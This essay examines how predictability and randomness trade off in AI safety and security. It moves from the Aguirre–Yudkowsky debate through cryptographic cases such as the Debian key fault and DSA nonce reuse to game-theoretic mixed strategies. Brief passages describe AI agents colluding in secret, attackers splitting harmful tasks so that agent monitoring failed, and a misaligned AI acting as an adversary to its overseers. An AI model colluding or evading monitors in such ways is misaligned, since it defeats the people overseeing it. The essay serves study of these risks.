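# Unpredictability and predictability in AI safety and cybersecurity

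## The dispute: predictable to its owner, unpredictable to its attacker

Predictability is the degree to which someone can foresee what a technical system will do. Safety engineers usually want more of it, because they show that a railway signal or an autopilot is safe by working out in advance how it will behave. People who defend systems against attack often want less, because an attacker can exploit what he can foresee, such as a guard's route or tomorrow's encryption key. These aims conflict when a system must be both safe to operate and hard to attack. Anthony Aguirre and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this conflict in a short public exchange in 2020 that began with autonomous weapons.

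### Aguirre's question

Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre (2020) argued for an international agreement on weapons that use AI to find and attack targets without a human decision on each strike. He gave the weapons' unpredictability as a reason to expect them to start or widen wars by accident.

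A commander who fields an autonomous weapon wants to know beforehand when it will act, against what sort of target and how. This is hard even without a clever enemy, since the weapon can easily encounter a situation unlike anything in its training data. But predictability also helps an enemy that has autonomous weapons of its own. If the enemy's engineers can foresee how the first weapon responds to a certain manoeuvre, they can build a machine that makes the manoeuvre and exploits the response. Aguirre noted that weapons developers were already planning to defeat drone swarms in this way, by predicting how a swarm moves and interfering with it.

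Aguirre expected the conflict to arise in the design of the software. Simple, clear rules make a weapon easier for its owner to predict, while freedom to improvise makes it more effective in a fight but harder for anyone, including its owner, to predict. Each side would also push its machines to react faster than the other side's. He thought this would probably lead to weapons that respond to one another in ways nobody can predict and too quickly for a person to intervene, and would make any built-in restraint a military disadvantage.

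Aguirre also made a rough calculation of expected deaths. Suppose that a war between human armies kills N soldiers and has a probability p of escalating into a nuclear exchange that kills M people. The expected deaths are N + pM. If machines replace the soldiers, the N deaths disappear, but the probability of escalation changes to q, and the expected deaths are qM. Replacing the soldiers therefore increases expected deaths whenever (q − p)M is greater than N. (Aguirre's post gives the difference as (q − p)(M − N), a slip that doesn't affect his point.) With N at 50,000 and M at one billion, the low end of his range, a rise of one in 20,000 in the probability of escalation would offset all the lives saved. Aguirre had no measurement of how large q − p would actually be.

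The setting has become less hypothetical since he wrote. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), the major military powers had by then committed to making autonomous weapons a core part of their forces.

Aguirre raised the central question of the dispute in the comments, after a reader remarked that the post seemed to contain no specific topic for technical AI safety research. He suggested studying whether designers can reconcile the need for predictability and control with the need for a system that an adversary cannot exploit, or whether these needs are "in hopeless tension". He thought the answer would matter well beyond weapons, in any world where several powerful AI systems compete hard.

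### Yudkowsky's four claims

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. His one-paragraph answer beneath Aguirre's post contains four independent claims.

1. Behaviour that nobody understands is probably on the way to an exploit, that is, to a working method of attack. Yudkowsky pointed to OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat every crash as a security problem. The developers believed that the program would not crash. It crashed, so at least one of their beliefs about it is false. Their belief that the program is secure rests on the same picture of how it works, and so that belief is now in doubt as well.

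2. Security should rest on behaviour that people understand. Yudkowsky named predictability, stability and control as the keys to resisting exploits, and expected this to hold for AI just as it does for ordinary computers.

3. Randomness helps only in a few narrow cases, where it varies some number within a range that the designers have fixed and understand. His examples are private keys (secret numbers that protect encrypted messages) and the memory addresses at which an operating system places the parts of a program. Designers randomise these, he observed, without randomising the code.

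4. Alignment work should not be taking place against an adversary at all. If an advanced AI system is already working against the people trying to align it, then in his view they lost long before, and Aguirre's question is "a moot point" for them.

Yudkowsky ended by hoping that Aguirre could now consider the question settled and move on, but other people continued to discuss it. One reader's reply grew too long for the thread and became a separate short post. Five years later, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) set out a research agenda on AI agents that interact across the internet. One of its starting points is close to Aguirre's: agents need free-form communication to handle a wide range of tasks, but this freedom also allows them to collude in secret or attack as a coordinated swarm.

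The main lesson of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is that a group of agents may lack safety properties that each of its members has. In one incident it describes, GTG-1002, attackers deliberately split harmful tasks across a system of agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed. So an owner who can predict what each agent will do may still be unable to predict what they will do together.

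Aguirre asked about *predictable* behaviour, and Yudkowsky answered partly about behaviour that people *understand*. A bank manager who sets a safe's combination by drawing numbers from a hat understands the safe completely but could not have predicted the combination. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing notions like these.

### Predictable to whom

A system is predictable to an observer who can foresee its behaviour from what they know. The last bus of the night is predictable to a passenger with the timetable but not to a visitor without one. So we can say whether a system is predictable only after specifying the observer.

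Min-entropy measures how hard a secret is for a given observer to guess in one try. It equals −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability of the value the observer thinks most likely. If a bank draws a four-digit PIN at random, a thief's best guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so the min-entropy is 13.3 bits. For the cardholder, who knows the PIN, p is 1 and the min-entropy is zero.

Min-entropy depends only on the most likely value because an attacker with one guess will choose that value. Suppose that customers choose their own PINs, that one in ten picks 1234, and that the rest are spread evenly over the other 9,999 numbers. The min-entropy falls to 3.3 bits. Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure, averages over all possible values and comes to 12.4 bits, nearly as high as for a random draw, even though a thief who tries 1234 will get in one time in ten.

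Whether a system uses chance is a separate matter. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. For example, when someone presses the button for the third floor, a lift goes up or down depending only on the floor it starts from. A randomised system's output also depends on a random draw, as with a music player on shuffle, where pressing the same button can play a different song each time.

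It is tempting to treat "deterministic" as another word for "predictable", and "randomised" as its opposite. Both equations fail.

A cipher, the procedure that turns a readable message into a scrambled one, can be entirely deterministic. The smallest version of AES, a widely used cipher, takes a 128-bit block of message and a 128-bit key and produces the scrambled block by a fixed series of steps. Anyone who has the key can predict every bit of the result. An eavesdropper who knows the steps but not the key faces 2¹²⁸ possible keys, roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸, and cryptographers know of no method much better than trying them. The cipher is predictable to its owner and unpredictable to an attacker only because the owner has the key. However, the same block under the same key always gives the same result, so an eavesdropper who has seen that result before will recognise it. Practical encryption schemes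 therefore usually add a fresh value for each message.

A fair die is the reverse case. Every throw is certain to land between one and six, but the best possible guess at the next throw is right only one time in six. Over 6,000 throws, the expected number of sixes is 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(6,000 × 1/6 × 5/6), or about 29. In about 95 out of 100 such runs, the number of sixes will fall between 943 and 1,057. A casino owner who pays out on sixes can use this to budget with some confidence, but it doesn't help a gambler who has to call each throw.

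A defence that uses chance can be predictable to its owner but not to its attacker. Suppose a guard throws a die each night to choose which of six doors to watch. The guard's employer can predict about how often each door will be watched over a year, but a burglar can't predict which door the guard will watch tonight. Game theorists call a rule that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy.

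The burglar in this example may know all about the die. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, except for its secret random values, and designs the attack against it. A locksmith turned thief who has practised for weeks on the same model of lock but does not have the key is an adaptive attacker, unlike a passer-by who tries door handles. Keeping a value secret is different from obscurity, which means keeping the design of the system secret. The thief's practice defeats a lock that was safe only because nobody knew how it worked, but it helps him much less against a lock that depends on its key alone.

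### Safety and security

Aguirre's two needs correspond roughly to two fields with different histories. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, divide the fields by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They note, however, that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 also counts malicious use under safety. The narrower meanings are more useful here because a predictable defence affects accidents and attackers differently.

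Lin and colleagues show the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may damage it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public formula. Bob repeats the computation and compares the results. If the checksum is 32 bits long and noise scrambles the message thoroughly, the damaged version will still match about once in 4.3 billion (2³²) cases, which is excellent protection against accidents. But an adversary, Eve, who alters the message on purpose also knows the formula, so she can compute a new checksum for her version, and Bob will accept it every time.

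Alice's remedy is a message authentication code, a check number that depends on a secret key as well as on the message. Bob shares the key, so he can compute the right number at once. With a good 32-bit code, Eve can do little better than guess, and each guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. (Real systems generally use longer codes.) A public checksum formula was enough to catch the noise because the noise didn't depend on the formula. Eve had studied the formula, so Alice needed a check number that Bob could predict but Eve could not.

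The fields do affect each other. In cases Lin and colleagues describe, an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car (a security breach) can cause a crash (a safety failure), and a propagandist can exploit an AI system's unintended but predictable bias. They also describe a trade-off much like Aguirre's. Making a system more transparent helps developers find its faults and earn users' trust, but it may also show attackers where the system is vulnerable.

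Safety verification means showing by proof, analysis or test that a system stays within stated limits. For example, a heater might switch off when the room reaches 22 °C, after which its hot radiators can warm the room by at most one more degree. This is enough to prove that a room starting below 22 °C will never pass 23 °C, provided that nothing else heats it. A test would run the heater for a winter and record the highest temperature, which is good evidence about similar winters and weaker evidence about others.

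If the heater instead draws its switch-off point at random between 20 and 22 °C every hour, nobody can predict the temperature at three o'clock, but the same argument still gives a limit of 23 °C. The engineer needs to predict the worst case, which the random draw doesn't change. Yudkowsky allowed this sort of bounded randomness as an exception. If the heater could draw any temperature, the proof would fail. The example has no attacker, so it shows only that engineers can sometimes verify a randomised system.

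The division by intent fits Yudkowsky's claim about adversaries less neatly. Lin and colleagues place misaligned objectives under safety because the builders of a misaligned AI system meant no harm, yet the system itself might behave like an attacker. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the Alignment Forum, compares the work to computer security for this reason, but describes the aim as building an AI system that does not become adversarial in the first place. The post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* illustrates the danger with a bridge that, if built slightly wrong, may itself search for weaknesses that will make it collapse.

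In a comment on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, one reader argued instead that designers need very low failure rates before any strong adversary exists, because a failure that begins by chance may turn into adversarial behaviour, which is hard to correct. Both positions allow that a badly built system could act against its makers, but they differ over whether the makers should design as if it already had.

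### What would count against each claim

Evidence could count against any of the four claims. The claim that behaviour nobody understands leads to exploits would be weaker if some poorly understood systems withstood adaptive attackers for long periods. The claim that security should rest on understood behaviour would be weaker if a system worked exactly as its engineers intended and attackers still defeated it because they could predict it as well as the engineers could. Supporters of that claim would at least have to specify who should understand the behaviour.

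The claim about randomness would be too strict if varying something as complicated as a program's code gave lasting protection, and too generous if attackers regularly got past random values drawn from a small, well-understood range. The claim about adversaries is the hardest to test, because it concerns AI systems more capable than any that people have had to align. But it already matters to people who work on alignment. If Yudkowsky is right, they can leave unpredictability to those who guard against outside attackers, but if he is wrong, they may need to keep some of their tests and checks unpredictable to the AI system they are examining.

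## Secret keys and secret designs

Cryptographers have long agreed that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key, which must be unpredictable. They call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born professor of German in Paris who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. Armies had begun to send orders by telegraph and needed ciphers that many officers could use in the field, where the enemy would sooner or later capture both equipment and people. His second rule was that a cipher should not need to be secret, and should cause no trouble if the enemy gets hold of it. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it more bluntly in 1949, as "the enemy knows the system". A former official at the US National Security Agency's computer security centre told the researcher Steven Bellovin that people there assumed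 the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

### Why the secret belongs in the key

Suppose a company sells 10,000 radios that scramble speech. If the radios are safe only because nobody outside the company knows how the scrambling works, a thief who takes one apart can listen to all 10,000, and the company has to design a new radio. If each radio has its own key instead, a thief who extracts the key from one can listen to only that radio, and its owner can load a new key in a minute.

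Engineers can also measure how hard a key is to guess. If a machine draws a 128-bit key with every value equally likely, the key has a min-entropy of 128 bits, and engineers can calculate how long a search would take. Nobody can do this for a design, because the calculation would need a probability for every design the attacker might think of. Those probabilities cannot be assumed equal, since engineers who learned from the same textbooks tend to arrive at similar designs. The key is also one of the narrow cases in which Yudkowsky allowed randomness.

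### Randomised encryption

When only a few messages are possible, an eavesdropper who can recognise a repeated message may learn its contents. Suppose a company director votes "yes" or "no" on Monday and again on Tuesday, sending each vote under deterministic encryption, and the two ciphertexts, or scrambled messages, are the same. If Monday's vote later becomes public, the eavesdropper also learns Tuesday's, without guessing the key.

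Deterministic encryption is even easier for the eavesdropper to attack in a public-key system, where the recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages and keeps a different key secret for decrypting them. She can encrypt "yes" herself with the published key and check whether the result matches the ciphertext she intercepted.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali solved this problem in the early 1980s by making encryption random. They also defined exactly what it means for a ciphertext to reveal nothing. In a common modern version of their definition, an eavesdropper chooses two messages, a coin toss decides which one is encrypted, and she has to tell from the ciphertext which it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient method lets her succeed with a probability noticeably above one half. Every deterministic public-key scheme fails this test, because she can encrypt both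 messages herself and see which result matches the ciphertext.

Their own scheme can be illustrated with small numbers. Bob chooses two secret primes, say 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77, together with the number 6. To send "yes", Alice picks a random number that isn't a multiple of 7 or 11, squares it and sends the remainder after dividing by 77. To send "no", she multiplies the square by 6 before taking the remainder. If her random number is 2, 3 or 5, "yes" becomes 4, 9 or 25, and "no" becomes 24, 54 or 73. Bob divides the number he receives by 7. Whichever number Alice picked, a "yes" leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 and a "no" leaves 3, 5 or 6, so he can read her vote. In practice, the primes are hundreds of digits long, and cryptographers know of no efficient way to tell a "yes" from a "no" without knowing them.

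Even Bob can't predict Alice's ciphertexts, but he can be certain of how they will decrypt. The scheme encrypts each yes-or-no answer as a number hundreds of digits long. Later schemes are far more compact.

### Stretching a short secret

Encryption on this model needs many random bits, and good physical sources of them can be slow. Most systems therefore use a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long stream of bits. A generator is secure if no efficient test can tell its output from truly random bits. Equivalently, nobody who has seen the stream so far, but not the seed, can feasibly predict the next bit noticeably better than chance.

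A million bits stretched from a 128-bit seed still have a min-entropy of at most 128 bits, because the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different streams. An attacker with unlimited time could try every seed until one matched the observed output. Whether the stream is predictable therefore depends on what an observer can compute as well as on what he knows. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, so cryptographers rely on designs that have survived years of attempts to break them.

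The generator is a first answer to Aguirre's question of whether control and unexploitability can go together. An engineer who has the seed can replay a failed run exactly, and two people who share it can produce the same stream in different places, while the stream looks like noise to everyone else. But this works only if attackers can't learn or guess the seed. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *When Private Keys are Public* that an attacker who knows all of a generator's inputs, and the order in which a program called it, can predict its output. They were studying a case in which attackers could do this.

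### The Debian fault

Debian is a widely used version of the Linux operating system, and OpenSSL is an encryption library that many other programs depend on. In September 2006 Debian made a small correction to its version of OpenSSL. A checking tool had warned that the library was reading memory before anything had been written there, which is usually a mistake. The correction stopped those reads, but it also stopped the library from mixing any seed material into its random number generator. The library still mixed in the length of each piece of seed material, but an attacker could work that out from the program.

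The only input that still varied much was the process ID, the number that the operating system gives to each running program. Debian's process IDs went up to about 32,768, so an affected machine could generate only about 32,768 different keys for a given key size and type of computer. (Debian Wiki gives 32,767, because zero is reserved for the core of the operating system.) If all the keys were equally likely, the min-entropy was log₂ 32,768, or 15 bits, slightly more than that of a random four-digit PIN. An attacker could also check guesses against the server's public key on his own computer, without the limit on wrong guesses that a cash machine imposes.

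An attacker who knew nothing about the machine had more keys to try. Yilek and colleagues allowed for three types of computer and three ways in which OpenSSL could treat a file of stored random data, giving 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 possible keys of each size. That raises the min-entropy to at most 18.2 bits. The actual figure was lower because about 80% of the weak certificates they found came from one type of computer, so an attacker would start there. Longer keys did not help, because a 4,096-bit key had as many possibilities as a 512-bit one. An attacker could generate the whole list in hours or days.

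Programs kept working and their keys encrypted and decrypted correctly, so owners would not notice that their machines had become predictable to attackers. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* (2008) that such flaws are easy to create by accident and hard to discover. The case supports Yudkowsky's view that security should rest on behaviour people understand, since whoever made the correction did not understand what the deleted code was for. It also shows a risk in his exception for keys, because a loss of randomness can be invisible.

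Debian announced the fault in May 2008. A key is easier to replace than a design, but installing the corrected software did not replace the weak keys already in use. Their owners had to do that separately. Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers almost daily and found 751 with weak keys, 30% of which still had them nearly six months later. In 24 cases a certificate authority, a company that vouches for a server's identity, issued a new certificate for the same weak key. Heninger (2017) reported in *Random number generation done wrong* that 31,111 machines accepting remote logins still had weak Debian keys in 2013.

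### Signatures that reveal the key

Digital signatures are a harder case, because both too little randomness and too much determinism can give away the key. A signature is a pair of numbers that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In two common schemes, DSA and ECDSA, the signer needs a fresh secret number k for each message and computes

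s = (h + xr)/k.

Here x is the private key, h is a number that anyone can compute from the message, and r is a number computed from k. The arithmetic is modulo q, a large public prime, so the signer keeps only remainders after division by q. The signature consists of r and s.

Suppose that a signer uses the same k for two different messages. Then r is the same in both signatures, and

s₁ = (h₁ + xr)/k and s₂ = (h₂ + xr)/k.

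Subtracting one from the other removes the private key and leaves k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂). Everything on the right is public, so an eavesdropper can compute k and then the private key, x = (s₁k − h₁)/r. Someone who can guess k needs only one signature. This is why the Debian Wiki told users to treat a DSA key as compromised if they had used it on an affected machine, even if they had created it safely elsewhere.

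The value k can also repeat without a programming error. Cisco's *FIPS and Deterministic ECDSA* describes virtual machines, simulated computers that may start from the same saved state. Two machines can then draw the same "random" k and sign different messages with it.

*Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (Pornin, 2013), a specification usually known as RFC 6979, removes the random draw. The signer feeds the private key and a digest of the message into a keyed scrambling function and takes k from the result. If the candidate is too large, the signer discards it and computes another, because reducing it to fit the range would make some values more likely than others. Different messages give unrelated values of k. Signing the same message twice repeats k, but the two signatures are then identical, so subtracting them reveals nothing to an eavesdropper. The private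 key in effect acts as a seed, and the values of k should be indistinguishable from random ones to anyone without it.

This makes a signing program much easier to test. Pornin published the exact signatures that particular keys should produce for the messages "sample" and "test", so programmers can check their program's output against them. Random signing has no single correct output, and Pornin noted that automatic tests can't reliably detect a poor source of randomness. His method still needs randomness once, to create the private key. It also brings back a mild form of the repeated "yes", since anyone can see that the same signer has signed the same message twice. This helps find duplicates but may harm anonymity in some voting systems.

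The details of how k is computed matter a great deal. PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote computers, had used its own method since long before RFC 6979. In *Switch to RFC 6979 for DSA nonce generation*, the note accompanying a 2024 repair, PuTTY's developer explained that he had never trusted Windows to supply good randomness. For one type of key, k should have had 521 bits, but PuTTY's method produced only 512, so the first nine were always zero. The min-entropy of k was still high enough that nobody could have guessed it. But each signature gave away about nine bits of information, and an attacker could combine about 60 signatures to work out the whole private key.

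### Putting the randomness back

Deterministic signing has its own weakness if an attacker can make the hardware miscalculate. Suppose he gets a device to sign the same message twice and, the second time, causes an error that changes h after the device has computed k. He then has two signatures with the same k but different values of h, as in the equations above. He may not know the faulty h, but if the error flipped a single bit, he can try each possibility and check the resulting private key against the public key.

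Attackers can cause such errors without opening the machine. A draft from the IRTF, a research body for internet protocols, cites RowHammer, which flips bits in parts of memory that the attacker should not be able to access, and Plundervolt, which disturbs a processor through its voltage and speed controls.

The newer remedy is hedged signing, in which the signer computes the per-message secret from the private key, the message and some fresh random bits, so repeating a message no longer repeats the secret. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), or FIPS 204, specifies ML-DSA, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-DSA uses different mathematics from DSA, but its deterministic form has a similar weakness. Hedged signing is the default in FIPS 204, according to the draft *Security Considerations for ML-DSA* (Connolly, 2026). If the random source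 fails and supplies only zeros, hedged signing becomes deterministic signing. The signer then loses the extra protection but does not expose the key outright, as in plain DSA. A programmer can also test the code exactly by supplying known values in place of the random bits.

Connolly sees no reason to prefer the deterministic version and advises using even a poor source of randomness rather than none. Preuß Mattsson, in *Hedged ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures*, proposed changing Pornin's specification to recommend hedging wherever induced faults are a concern. According to the IRTF draft, however, NIST warns about faults but still considers deterministic ECDSA a possible choice for devices without good randomness. Fresh randomness protects against attacks that compare two runs, but designers still have to protect the hardware because hedging does not stop every attack. Jendral, Preuß Mattsson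 and Dubrova (2024), in *A Single-Trace Fault Injection Attack on Hedged Module Lattice Digital Signature Algorithm*, presented a fault attack on the hedged version of ML-DSA.

### Hiding the design as well

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Designers can follow it without publishing everything. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, accept that hiding the design of a well-built system may make it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to find out how it works. Governments often keep the ciphers for their own classified messages secret, possibly as extra protection for designs that would be safe to publish.

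In a 2004 article, the American law professor Peter Swire argued that whether hiding a defence helps depends on how well the hidden defence stops a first attack, how many attacks there will be, how much attackers learn from each one and pass on to others, and whether the defender can change the defence in between. A tripwire hidden in a garden may well catch a burglar who has one chance and no warning. Someone attacking a popular program can buy a copy, try thousands of attacks on it at home and publish the one that works. Disclosure also helps defenders when outsiders can suggest repairs, as they do for open-source software, but an army gains little from publishing the position of its mines. On Swire's account, secrecy therefore suits a unique physical defence much better than software with millions of copies.

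The usual objection is that designers come to rely on the secret. TETRA, a radio system that many police forces use, kept its ciphers confidential for decades. In 2023 researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue published an analysis of the ciphers, which they had worked out from a radio. One cipher had an 80-bit key that a hidden step cut to 32 bits, leaving about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. Customers who saw only the advertised length could not have known this. Hall and colleagues call such reliance risky at best, and add that secrecy weakens systems indirectly over time.

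However, publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults. Debian's code was public for the nearly two years that the fault lasted. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes noticing the fault almost a year before the announcement and not reporting it. Besides access to a design, outsiders need a reason to look for faults and somewhere to report them.

### What carries over to AI

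Hall and colleagues examined what this history could teach people who argue about transparency in AI, drawing mainly on security researchers' disclosure practices. One is to set out a threat model, which describes the attacks a system should withstand and under what conditions. Hall and colleagues want AI developers to be equally exact about what they do *not* guarantee, so that anyone who thinks of a new danger can check whether the developer has covered it. For example, the maker of a medical chatbot might specify that its tests covered only adults' questions in English, so that a children's hospital would know to run its own tests.

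The paper also recommends clear procedures for reporting faults. Software companies once threatened researchers who found weaknesses, but many now pay them. The paper reports that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools still forbid or discourage such research, and that developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings before publication. Ordinary users can't assess an AI system or a cipher themselves, but they benefit if independent experts can. The paper compares this to the certification and regulation that let people trust a bridge without studying engineering.

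They give anonymised data as an example of the benefits of outside scrutiny. Companies and governments once assumed that they could safely publish records about people after removing the names. Researchers then identified individuals in data released by AOL and Netflix, which made organisations more cautious and encouraged work on methods with exact guarantees. If the weakness had been kept secret, people in the next release would have been just as exposed.

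The comparison fails on the most useful part of Kerckhoffs's principle, the separation of the design from the secret. A cipher's designer can publish the method and keep only a short key secret. An AI model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may include private or copyrighted material, so publishing the untrained design explains little and publishing the data may harm people. Releasing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, carries a similar risk, because outsiders can sometimes extract training data from them. A developer also can't replace the weights as easily as a key.

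Developers also face a trade-off when deciding whether to publish the measures they use to train and assess AI systems. If a bank publishes the exact score that its lending model calculates, applicants can fill in their forms to raise the score without becoming more likely to repay. But hiding the score makes it hard for outsiders to check whether it is fair. Hall and colleagues found no good parallel to this trade-off in security, where publishing a sound cipher doesn't weaken it.

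## Choosing at random against an opponent who can predict you

A random key protects a message because an attacker has too many keys to try. A guard may have only two gates to choose between, so a thief will often guess correctly. Choosing at random can still reduce what the thief takes, and game theory gives a way to calculate the reduction.

### Two gates and one guard

Suppose a warehouse has two gates. A thief can steal goods worth £3,000 through the first gate or £2,000 through the second. One guard can cover one gate, and a thief who meets him gets nothing. If the guard always stands at the first gate, a thief who has watched for a week will go to the second and take £2,000. If he always stands at the second, the thief will take £3,000. The first gate is therefore the best fixed post, but the warehouse still loses £2,000 a night.

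Now suppose the guard makes a random draw each evening and goes to the first gate with probability p. A thief who tries the first gate succeeds only when the guard is at the second, so he expects 3(1 − p). A thief who tries the second gate expects 2p. He will choose whichever is larger. Raising p lowers one figure and raises the other, so the guard does best by making them equal:

3(1 − p) = 2p, which gives p = 0.6.

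Either gate is then worth 1.2 to the thief on average. He can know the 0.6 exactly and still do no better.

The guard can't do better than this if the thief also plays well. A thief who picks the first gate with probability 0.4 expects to gain 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 when the guard is at the first gate and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 when he is at the second. So the lowest average loss the guard can guarantee and the highest average gain the thief can guarantee are both 1.2. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that these two amounts are always equal in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and each side has a finite number of choices. This is the minimax theorem, and the shared amount is called the value of the game.

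The thief's best guess about the guard's position is right 60% of the time, so the secret protecting the warehouse has only 0.74 bits of min-entropy, compared with 128 bits for an ordinary cryptographic key. Choosing the position at random still cuts the average loss by 40%, though it doesn't stop the thefts, and on a bad night the guard still loses 3.

### What the thief can see

The same draw can be useless or harmful in other circumstances. Suppose the danger is a fire that is equally likely to start at either gate, and the guard can put it out if he is there. Standing at the first gate loses 2 half the time, or 1 on average. The random rule loses 1.2 on average, because it sometimes sends the guard to the less valuable gate.

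A thief who learns the result of each evening's draw, perhaps by bribing a clerk, goes to the unguarded gate. He takes 2 on 60% of nights and 3 on the rest, an average of 2.4. The guard would have done better to stay at the first gate every night, even if everyone knew it, because the thief would then have taken only 2 a night.

| What the guard faces | Average loss, always at first gate | Average loss, first gate with probability 0.6 |
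|---|---|---|
| A fire, equally likely at either gate | 1 | 1.2 |
| A thief who knows the rule but not tonight's draw | 2 | 1.2 |
| A thief who also knows tonight's draw | 2 | 2.4 |

### A thousand predictions

If the guard and the thief meet night after night, the guard might hope to learn the thief's habits. A simpler contest shows the limits of such learning. In each of 1,000 rounds, a forecaster predicts yes or no, and an adversary then sets the answer. If the forecaster follows a deterministic rule that the adversary knows, the adversary can work out each prediction in advance and set the opposite answer. The forecaster will then be wrong all 1,000 times, however clever the rule, while the better of "always yes" and "always no" would have been right at least 500 times on the same answers.

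A random draw removes most of this disadvantage. In the randomised weighted-majority rule, the forecaster gives each of the two constant guesses a starting weight of 1 and chooses between them with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round he multiplies the weight of the wrong guess by a penalty, which should be about 0.93 for a contest of this length. With T rounds and N guesses, his expected errors exceed those of the best guess by at most √(T ln N / 2). Here the best guess makes at most 500 errors and the excess is at most √(1,000 × 0.693 / 2), or about 19, so he should expect at most about 519 errors.

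Tossing a fair coin would do slightly better, with 500 expected errors. The weights help when one answer is much more common than the other. If 900 of the 1,000 answers are "yes", always guessing "yes" gives 100 errors and the weighted rule gives at most about 119 on average, while tossing the coin still averages 500.

The computer scientists Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the weighted-majority method. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, went through the proofs for a version that halves the weight of each wrong guess. Without randomness, the forecaster follows whichever side has more weight. Every error means that at least half the weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. If the best guess makes m errors, its weight is still (1/2)ᵐ, and the total can't be smaller than that. After M errors by the forecaster, therefore,

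(1/2)ᵐ ≤ N(3/4)ᴹ, which gives M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ N).

With 500 errors and two guesses, this limit is 1,207, which guarantees nothing in a contest of 1,000 rounds. An adversary can always put slightly more than half the weight on the wrong side, so that the forecaster makes an error and learns very little from it. If the forecaster chooses at random in proportion to the weights, he has nearly an even chance of being right in such a round. His probability of error equals the share of the weight that is wrong, and the total weight falls by half that share. The limit on his expected errors becomes 1.39m + 2 ln N, or about 695. Multiplying the weight of a wrong guess by 0.93, instead of halving it, lowers the limit to 519.

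The adversary may know the rule, the current weights and every past draw, but must not know the next draw. This condition is easy to break by accident. A forecaster whose random numbers came from a generator like Debian's faulty one, with 32,768 possible starting states, might be safe for only about 20 rounds. By then, an adversary who tried every state would probably find only one that matched the predictions so far, and could use it to make nearly all the remaining 980 predictions wrong.

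### The dispute over randomness

Yudkowsky was sceptical about randomness long before his exchange with Aguirre. In *Worse Than Random* (2008), he described a lock with 160,000 possible combinations and a program that keeps trying 0-0-0-0. Trying combinations at random is far better, taking 160,000 attempts on average, but only because a combination that has failed once will fail again. A program that works through the list in order never repeats a failed combination, and needs about 80,000 attempts on average. Yudkowsky concluded that if randomness improves a method, some step of it was doing worse than random, and that anyone who knows this should usually be able to design a better method without randomness.

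The warehouse fire illustrates the standard argument for his view. Staying at the first gate loses 1 on average and staying at the second loses 1.5, so any mixture of the two loses an amount in between. In any decision where the probabilities are known and don't depend on the choice, a mixture can't beat the best of the options it mixes.

Yudkowsky made an exception for adversaries, against whom "entropy can act as an antidote to intelligence", and another for cases where using all one's knowledge would take too much computing. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* he argued that the random forecaster's better limit belongs to the first exception. The limit no longer holds if the adversary gets a copy of the random numbers, so the random forecaster isn't making cleverer predictions. Yudkowsky expected the deterministic version to do better on ordinary problems, where nobody is reading the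 rule and working against it. One reader found that it did in a simulation, but the simulated forecasters' errors were independent of one another, which is very different from facing an adversary.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of computation, replied in the comments. He accepted the argument about known probabilities, but pointed out that programmers rarely know them. In an example equivalent to his, a storeroom has two shelves of 500 boxes each. One shelf has 250 full boxes, and all the other boxes are empty. A clerk has to find out which shelf has the full boxes by opening as few boxes as possible. If he opens them in a fixed order, someone who knows the order can arrange the boxes so that he has to open 251. If he picks boxes at random, each has a one in four chance of being full, so he needs to open about four on average, however the boxes are arranged.

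Aaronson took the average over the clerk's own draws, which the clerk controls, and the worst case over arrangements, about which the clerk may know nothing. This answers some readers' objection that he was comparing a worst case with an average. Yudkowsky did not dispute the mathematics, but he wanted computer scientists to stop saying "the worst case" and instead describe an adversary who can read everything except the random numbers.

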